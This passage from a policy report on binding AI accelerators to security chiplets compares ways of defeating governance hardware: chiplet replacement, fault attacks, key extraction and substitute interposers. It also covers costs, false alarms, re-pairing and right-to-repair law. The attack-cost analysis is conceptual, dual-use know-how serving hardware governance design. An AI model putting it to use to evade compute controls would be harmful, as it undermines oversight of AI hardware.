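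| Time | Under an hour to over four months | 0 to 6 | 0 to 10 |
| Expertise | No special skill to experts in several fields | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public information to closely guarded secrets | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 samples to over 100 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 |
| Removing the package | Simple to very difficult; extra points under access | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 |
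| Equipment | None to several kinds of rare or custom equipment | 0 to 7 | 0 to 8 |

Equipment that costs up to €10,000 usually counts as standard, and equipment that costs over €200,000 counts as bespoke. Evaluators can also add up to 9 identification points if they used special samples, such as ones that let them switch off protections. ENISA also asks them to consider "sibling products", which are similar devices on sale with fewer protections. An attacker could practise on an unbound version of the same accelerator, which would be a sibling product.

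Suppose that developing a way to replace a security chiplet takes two months (5 points), an expert (5), confidential design documents (2), 50 accelerators (2) and bespoke equipment (5). Repeating it takes three days (4), an expert (4) and bespoke equipment (6), with no further points for knowledge or samples. The total is 33 points, 19 for development and 14 for repetition.

If the yield falls from 95 to 50 per cent, the average number of accelerators needed for one success rises from about one to two. Both numbers are below 10, so the exploitation score stays the same, but the added cost given by the formula rises from $8,700 to $39,000. ENISA's extra points for packages reflect the risk of fatal damage, but a package with a relatively high risk gets only 3 points over both phases. Those points are also meant for the work of reaching a chip before attacking it, whereas replacing a chiplet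 is mostly work on the package.

The ratings also don't account for how many devices the attacker wants to unlock. A €1 million machine receives the bespoke rating, but it adds only €100 to the cost of each accelerator if the attacker uses it to unlock 10,000. An exploitation that takes just under a week scores only one point more than one that takes just under a day, but the attacker would need several times as many workstations to unlock accelerators at the same rate.

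ENISA's method handles one kind of class break well. If the identification phase reveals a master key common to every device, evaluators generally give no points for exploitation, which corresponds to a *c* near zero. But evaluators then add the two phases' scores, and the total doesn't distinguish an attack that is hard only the first time from one that is hard every time. Anyone using the method for accelerators should report the two scores separately.

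The usual amount of testing is also small compared with the attack in the example. ENISA expects testing a new smart-card chip to take about three person-months, while $50 million would pay for 200 person-years, assuming $250,000 per person-year. Evaluators can extrapolate from partial results, but they could easily miss a method that takes a large team years to develop.

Despite these limits, the ratings would suit some parts of a binding design. Like a smart-card chip, a security chiplet is small and protects keys, so evaluators could rate how hard those keys are to extract. They might assess a module on the circuit board with a separate method, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), which distinguishes between macroscopic, microscopic and nanoscale work.

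### Putting the root of trust in the interposer

A group mainly at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus and Texas A&M University has argued for putting the root of trust in an active interposer instead of a security chiplet. Their objections to the chiplet have grown over time. In *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust*, Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019) accepted a chiplet from a trusted factory as an alternative, but warned that it might limit bandwidth because all traffic between the other chiplets would have to pass through it.

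The group (Nabeel and colleagues, 2020) rejected this alternative because of the bottleneck and because having to make both an interposer and a chiplet in trusted factories could undermine the savings from buying ordinary chiplets. Williams and colleagues, who also worry about an untrusted chiplet manufacturer, add that a hidden malicious circuit in the network between the dies could bypass a chiplet's defences.

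The 2020 design has 64 small Arm processor cores in four chiplets, with four more chiplets for memory. Their traffic passes through the interposer, which attaches the sender's identity to each request so that one chiplet cannot impersonate another. A monitor in front of each memory chiplet checks every request against a list of permissions and blocks any that the list does not allow. In simulations, the monitors stopped one core from overwriting another's results and a malicious core from writing a secret key to shared memory.

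The monitors and related circuits increased power use by about 13 per cent and the delay on the slowest signal path by about 1 per cent, compared with the same interposer design without them. Williams and colleagues report that a secured active interposer used 3.2 per cent less total power than an unsecured system with a passive interposer. These results don't conflict, because they have different baselines. Part of the 3.2 per cent saving may come from the active interposer itself, which can also regulate voltage and strengthen signals.

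Both papers address malicious chiplets, not owners who take packages apart. Nabeel and colleagues (2020) assume trusted assembly and a trusted operating environment. Their example customer is a government agency that wants to use cheap commercial chiplets without trusting them. That agency has good reason to keep the interposer, whereas the owner of a bound accelerator may want to replace it. Williams and colleagues also leave secure boot to future work.

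Some arguments for the interposer are therefore weaker when the aim is binding. The bottleneck is a serious problem for a chiplet that inspects all traffic, but not for one that only proves its identity and supplies keys. The choice of manufacturing process could also help an attacker. The researchers propose older processes, such as 65 or 90 nanometres, partly because trusted domestic factories can provide them, but so can many other factories, including some that might make a substitute interposer for a state attacker.

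### What each location makes the attacker do

The table compares six places to put the governance function, assuming the attacker wants to use the compute dies without restriction. It doesn't rank them by measured cost because no one has tested these designs against each other.

| Location | Work on each accelerator | What mainly determines the cost | Possible class break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module on the circuit board | Remove, replace or rewire a part outside the package | Ordinary repair labour | A cheap imitation module |
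| Unpaired chiplet | Open the package and fit another genuine chiplet or an imitation | Yield for a small die; supply of chiplets | A key from one chiplet, though the package work remains |
| Paired chiplet with a gate | Force the compute die's check to succeed | Fault equipment, and how often the attack must be repeated | A flaw in the start-up program |
| Paired chiplet with a dependency | Supply what is missing, or extract the keys of that pair | Work on each pair; yield if the dies must move | Missing data that is the same for every die |
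| Active interposer | Move the compute dies to a substitute interposer | Designing the substitute; yield for large dies | A flaw in the software that sets permissions |
| Compute die | Disturb or edit circuits on the die itself | Skill and precision, multiplied by the number of checks | A firmware flaw or stolen licensing key |

The board module is the easiest target because the attacker never has to open the package. If *F* is $1 million, *c* is $500, *y* is 99 per cent, and *N* and *V* keep their earlier values, the added cost is about $900 per accelerator. A dependency could make a board module harder to bypass, but the module's wires would still be easy to reach.

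If the chiplet is unpaired, the attacker still has to work inside the package, but the die is small and has relatively few contacts, so the attacker could plausibly reach a high yield with practice. An attacker who uses genuine chiplets needs one for every accelerator, so supply may limit the attack more than cost does, unless the attacker has extracted a key.

Once the dies are paired, an attacker facing a gate would probably attack the check rather than the chiplet. A fault attack doesn't require removing any die, so it might destroy few accelerators, but its effect may last only until the next restart. According to Petrie and Aarne, Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. Not every interruption means restarting every accelerator, but an attacker whose method lasts only until a restart would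 still need fault equipment at the data centre for the whole run.

If the binding depends on fresh data, the attacker might extract the pair's keys and build an imitation chiplet. In that case, *c* includes the cost of a separate key extraction for every accelerator. The attacker might instead rebuild the connections that the chiplet controls. A dependency on shared firmware could be cheaper to defeat than a well-built gate.

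The active interposer forces the attacker to move large dies, and it may also contain the network and voltage regulators that those dies need. Suppose an accelerator has two compute dies and each has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the move, so both survive 64 per cent of the time. If designing a substitute interposer raises *F* to $100 million, and new interposers and memory raise *c* to $10,000, the added cost is $42,500 per accelerator. That is almost five times the cost of replacing a small chiplet at a 95 per cent yield. The higher cost comes from the difficulty of rebuilding the package, not from any monitoring in the interposer.

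If the function is on the compute die, the attacker has to modify the die itself. Petrie and Aarne expect this to require advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, and ENISA rates high-end versions of that tool as bespoke. The tool's price matters less than the time spent on each die, especially if the designer has spread thousands of checks across it. Putting the function on the compute die is not automatically the safest choice, because a single check in firmware would be much easier to defeat.

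A paired chiplet with a strong dependency could cost about as much to defeat, but only if the compute die has equally good enforcement circuits. The owner could also attack the connections between the dies.

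## What does binding cost the manufacturer and the lawful owner?

Binding adds manufacturing cost to every accelerator, including the many that nobody will ever try to unlock. Under the assumptions below, it adds at most about 1 per cent of the accelerator's price. Lawful owners face larger risks from false alarms, repair restrictions, and whoever controls the security chiplet's permissions.

### An extra die in every package

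The manufacturer has to make or buy the security chiplet, mount it, test it and pair it with the compute dies. Many accelerators already have an interposer or bridges, so the chiplet does not require a new kind of package. The figures in this estimate are illustrative, and none comes from a manufacturer.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Chiplet and mounting | $10 in total | $10 |
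| Testing and pairing | 30 extra seconds on a tester that costs $360 an hour | $3 |
| Ruined packages | The extra die ruins 0.5 per cent of packages, each containing $10,000 of parts | $50 |
| Design work | $100 million, spread over 1 million accelerators | $100 |

The total is $163, or about 0.5 per cent of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. If the extra die ruined 2 per cent of packages, the total would rise to $313, or about 1 per cent. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that governance hardware becomes a significant burden when it adds 1 to 2 per cent to costs in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations require it, or 20 per cent if it has high-level support. Binding could fit within even the lowest limit, but the rest of the governance system would have to fit within it too.

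Binding costs the manufacturer more in ruined packages than in the chiplets themselves, because a bound accelerator cannot work without its security chiplet. If a compute die has a few faulty processing units, the manufacturer can often switch them off and sell the product as a lower grade. It cannot do this when the security chiplet is dead, so a $10 part can waste two good compute dies and all their memory.

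The factory can reduce this waste by testing each chiplet before mounting it. It could also mount the chiplet first and check its connections before adding the expensive dies. Pairing should come after these tests, because a compute die permanently paired with a faulty chiplet is useless, even before packaging.

### A published cost model

Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh (2025), in *Security Helper Chiplets*, modelled the cost of moving security functions onto a separate chiplet. They compared this with building the functions into one large chip or into every chiplet. Their formula for the manufacturing cost of a package is

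*C* = *C_int* + Σ (*C_i* + *A_i*)/*Y_i*^*p_i*

*C_int* is the cost of the interposer. For each chiplet *i*, *C_i* is the cost of the die, *A_i* is the cost of placing it, *Y_i* is the bonding yield per contact, and *p_i* is the number of contacts.

The formula divides each chiplet's cost by its own bonding yield, so it counts only that chiplet as lost when a bond fails. If a $10 security chiplet fails to bond 0.5 per cent of the time, the loss is about 5 cents per good package. If each failure ruins the whole package, as in the table above, the loss is $50. The model therefore probably understates the cost of adding a chiplet to an expensive accelerator.

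Separate chiplets save money on design because manufacturers can reuse them. Aghanoury and colleagues assume that 10 per cent of the design work is new for each product variant and the rest is shared. Six variants then need 1.5 times the design work of one (6 × 0.1 + 0.9), while six separate large chips would need six times the design work of one. With manufacturing included, chiplets became cheaper overall with more than six variants.

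This break-even point may not apply to accelerators. The modelled products start at 20 square millimetres and grow in steps of 10, while an accelerator's compute die can measure 800 square millimetres. An accelerator maker may also sell fewer than six variants, although several makers could share one security chiplet. Sharing would spread the design cost but also help attackers, since an attack developed for one product might work on the others.

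The security chiplet can also use an older, cheaper manufacturing process. Aghanoury and colleagues assume a 65-nanometre process for it and a 7-nanometre process for the alternatives. To simulate the effect on speed, they added delays of 2 or 8 clock cycles to certain processor instructions. They concluded that security checks on frequent events should stay on the main chip, while checks on infrequent events could move to a chiplet. A binding check once a second is very infrequent by this standard, so it should not noticeably slow an accelerator.

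### When the security chiplet fails

If 0.1 per cent of security chiplets failed each year (an assumed rate), a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 a year. At that rate, security chiplet failures would have added about two interruptions to the 466 in Meta's Llama 3 training run. The interruptions would be minor, but the owner would also permanently lose the accelerators, which cost $30,000 each.

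A manufacturer could put two security chiplets in each package and pair both with the compute dies, so that the accelerator works if either chiplet does. If each chiplet has a 0.001 chance of failing in the first year and they fail independently, the chance that both fail that year is one in a million, and the expected loss across the fleet is about 0.1 accelerators. Other arrangements balance reliability and security differently.

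| Arrangement | Accelerators lost in the first year | What the attacker must defeat |
|---|---|---|
| One chiplet | 100 | That chiplet |
| Two, either of which is enough | 0.1 | Whichever is easier |
| Two, both required | 200 | Both |
| Three, any two of which are enough | 0.3 | The two easiest |

Over five years without repairs, the fleet would lose about 500 accelerators if each had one security chiplet, and 2 or 3 if each had two and could run on either. Replacing the 500 would cost $15 million. By the earlier estimate, a second chiplet would add $63 to each accelerator for parts, testing and ruined packages, or $6.3 million for the fleet. Redundancy would therefore save money, but the cost of the second chiplets would offset about 40% of the savings on replacements.

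The chiplets' failures would not be fully independent, because the chiplets share a package, a power supply and perhaps a design. If 1 per cent of each chiplet's failures also disabled the other, the fleet would lose about one accelerator a year to these shared failures, ten times as many as it would lose to independent failures. Using two different designs would reduce shared failures, but when either chiplet is enough, an attacker can choose to attack the weaker design.

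A spare chiplet also lets an attacker destroy one chiplet while trying to extract its key and still have a working accelerator. The surviving chiplet could report that the other has stopped responding, and an inspector could then examine the package, but this helps only if the owner admits inspectors. Requiring any two of three chiplets is harder to attack and still reliable, but it needs more parts and more complicated pairing.

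### False alarms and missing licences

A working chiplet can also stop a lawful accelerator by mistake. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be infrequent but do not set a maximum rate. If the compute die checked the chiplet every second, the rate would have to be extremely low, because 100,000 accelerators would make about 3 trillion checks a year. If one check in a billion failed by accident and each failure stopped an accelerator, there would be about 3,150 false stops a year. Each could interrupt a training run that uses thousands of other accelerators.

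The compute die could instead stop only after three failed checks in a row. If the errors are independent, this almost eliminates false stops, and it gives an attacker who disconnects the chiplet only about three seconds of extra computing. A loose connection or a dip in voltage might still spoil several checks in a row, so the die should allow a restart rather than disable itself permanently. If each of the 3,150 false alarms destroyed an accelerator, the owner would lose about 3 per cent of the fleet every year.

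If the security chiplet needs licences from outside, the owner also depends on the organisation that issues them. Petrie notes that a broken communication channel could leave chips without new licences, and that destroying all the signing keys would disable the chips permanently. He recommends encrypted backups of the keys in several places and licences that last long enough for the owner to restore contact, perhaps days. In an emergency, someone could carry the licences to the data centre on a storage device.

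Some data centres are deliberately cut off from outside networks, and their owners may not want accelerators to send anything out. Petrie estimates that his off-switch would have to send about 10 kilobytes of nonces for each round of licences. His estimate is too low for a chip with 10,000 security blocks, whose 16-byte nonces would total 160 kilobytes. A security chiplet that issued allowances to the compute die could reduce this to one 16-byte nonce, which the owner could inspect much more easily.

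### Who should be able to re-pair the dies?

Most repairs do not affect the pairing, because a technician can replace a fan, a power component or a whole circuit board while leaving the package intact. Re-pairing is necessary only when someone replaces a die inside the package. The ability to re-pair is dangerous even if lawful owners rarely need it.

Anyone who can authorise a new pairing could pair the compute die with an imitation chiplet. Anyone who can open a debug mode might be able to run the die without the check. Anyone who can clear a returned die's pairing record for reuse can produce unpaired dies, which a thief would otherwise have to steal from the factory. In the design that Semiconductor Engineering describes, the main security chiplet sets the rules for adding chiplets, enabling debug access, updating firmware and retiring parts. This keeps the rules consistent, but anyone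 who controls those rules can remove the protection.

| Policy | Benefit to the owner | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| No re-pairing | No repair key for anyone to steal or misuse | A bad batch of chiplets permanently disables many accelerators |
| Re-pairing by the manufacturer | One company can approve a repair quickly | A stolen key, a corrupt employee or a government order can unlock accelerators; the company can also refuse repairs |
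| Re-pairing approved by several parties | No single party can unlock an accelerator | Parties can collude, or block repairs by disagreeing or failing to respond |

Without re-pairing, the example fleet, worth $3 billion in total, loses $3 million of accelerators a year. If a defective batch left 5 per cent of the chiplets with the same fault, the owner could lose 5,000 accelerators worth $150 million. The manufacturer would then face strong pressure to provide a way around the binding, but a secure design should make any such workaround impossible.

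A re-pairing system could require approval from several parties by adapting Petrie and Aarne's scheme for firmware updates. In that scheme, a device accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* listed parties have signed it, and ignores duplicate signatures from the same party. The required number can depend on what the update changes. The re-pairing system could, for example, require signatures from three of five parties to re-pair one named die, and never accept a command that unlocks every die.

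If each of five keys had an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen, a thief would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of obtaining at least three. A lawful repair would have the same chance of being blocked if each party had an independent 5 per cent chance of being unavailable. Independence is doubtful in a political dispute, because allied governments may act together. Secret approvals are also hard to rule out. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves that a party approved an update, but proving that a party did not sign one would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key.

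The best policy for a security chiplet inside the package is probably to allow no re-pairing. Re-pairing would help a lawful owner only if someone replaced the failed chiplet, and no published result shows that repairers can do this reliably in a finished package. An attacker with a re-pairing key could use it on every accelerator they had the equipment to open. Spare chiplets already paired at the factory would cover most individual failures without giving anyone the ability to re-pair.

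### Is a bound accelerator an accelerator with a kill switch?

Owners may object that a component able to stop their accelerator is a kill switch. Nvidia faced this suspicion in July 2025 over the H20, an AI chip it sold to China. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company and asked for an explanation and supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies as mature. A translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* refers to risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors". Xinhua's report gives no technical evidence that the H20 has either.

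The suspicion may have cost Nvidia sales. Within two weeks, anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government or national-security work (Bloomberg Government, *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025). The authorities may have had other motives, but a manufacturer that openly added a stopping mechanism would have to expect similar resistance from foreign customers.

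Nvidia denies that its chips have kill switches or backdoors and argues that they never should. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such controls single points of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could use stored keys to read encrypted messages, and researchers found serious flaws in the system. Nvidia also compares a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It instead favours monitoring and update software that works with the user's knowledge and consent.

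Some of Nvidia's objection concerns secret controls, but a government could require binding openly. Binding also does not have to give anyone remote control. A security chiplet that meters usage and accepts no outside commands could stop the accelerator by failing, but nobody could order it to do so. The chiplet becomes a remote kill switch if it accepts a stop command or needs licences that someone can refuse to renew. Nvidia's objection is strong in that case, because even a fully documented switch is outside the owner's control and gives attackers a valuable target.

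Petrie and Aarne propose an open design, which outsiders could check against scans of sampled chips. Petrie also recommends taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. A separate security chiplet makes such inspection cheaper, since inspectors could destroy 300 of the small dies before assembly instead of 300 accelerators.

As with inspections for tampering, a random sample of 300 chiplets would very probably reveal a hidden change made to 1 per cent of them, but would probably miss a change made only to the few going to one ministry. A suspicious buyer should therefore sample its own deliveries. Even a perfect inspection of the chiplets would not rule out backdoors in the compute dies, which buyers of ordinary accelerators already have to trust.

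Another answer is to share control of the keys among several parties, perhaps including the buyer's government. But if an accelerator needs regular licences and *k* of *n* parties must approve each one, any *k* can license it against the others' wishes, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop it by refusing to sign. Raising *k* therefore makes unauthorised use harder but a shutdown easier. With five parties and three required signatures, any three can license the accelerator or stop it. If four signatures were required, any two could stop it.

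Petrie and Aarne also consider a minimum level of operation that nobody can revoke, so that the accelerator would run at reduced performance even if every party refused further permission. This would limit the harm from a shutdown, but a generous minimum would weaken the governance function, and a very low one would hardly reassure the owner. If researchers found a security flaw in this permanent version, the authorities could not fix it without the owner's cooperation.

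### Repair laws and parts pairing

Some US states restrict manufacturers' power to prevent repairs. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024) defines parts pairing as using software to identify components by a unique identifier. For products first made and sold after 1 January 2025, it forbids manufacturers from using parts pairing to block a working replacement part, even one they have not approved, or to reduce a product's performance.

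A bound accelerator would do much of what this law forbids, but the law covers only equipment that people generally use for personal, family or household purposes. It also exempts products that have never been on retail sale to consumers. Accelerators made for data centres should therefore fall outside it. A gaming card might be covered, which matters if a manufacturer uses the same bound dies in both products.

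Colorado's law may reach further. According to a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2026), the law bars manufacturers of covered products from withholding repair information and parts, and has applied to digital electronic equipment since 1 January 2026. iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole* lists exemptions for products such as vehicles, medical devices and game consoles, but none for data-centre equipment. Whether the law would prevent binding depends on its rules for parts and on whether a company that buys accelerators counts as a consumer.

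Technology companies tried to narrow the Colorado law in 2026. Colorado General Assembly's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026) describes a bill that would have exempted information technology equipment intended for critical infrastructure. To decide whether equipment qualified, the attorney general would have considered whether manufacturers sold it under business or government contracts and not normally at retail. The Senate passed the bill 22 to 13, but a House committee rejected it on 27 April. KUNC's *State lawmakers stand up for Colorado's landmark right to repair consumer protections* (2026) reports that IBM and Cisco supported the bill, and that its backers feared attackers would exploit repair information. iFixit argues that Cisco wanted to protect its monopoly on servicing its own equipment.

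Both arguments apply to binding, since a re-pairing tool would help attackers, while a manufacturer that kept it private could control the repair market. Oregon's definition of a repair tool explicitly includes a mechanism that pairs a new part, and manufacturers must offer owners any such tool that they give to authorised repairers. The law exempts tools that override anti-theft or privacy protections, but only if the owner set those protections. If a state extended these rules to data-centre accelerators, a manufacturer that gave its authorised repairers a re-pairing tool would also have to offer it to the people whom binding is meant to restrain.
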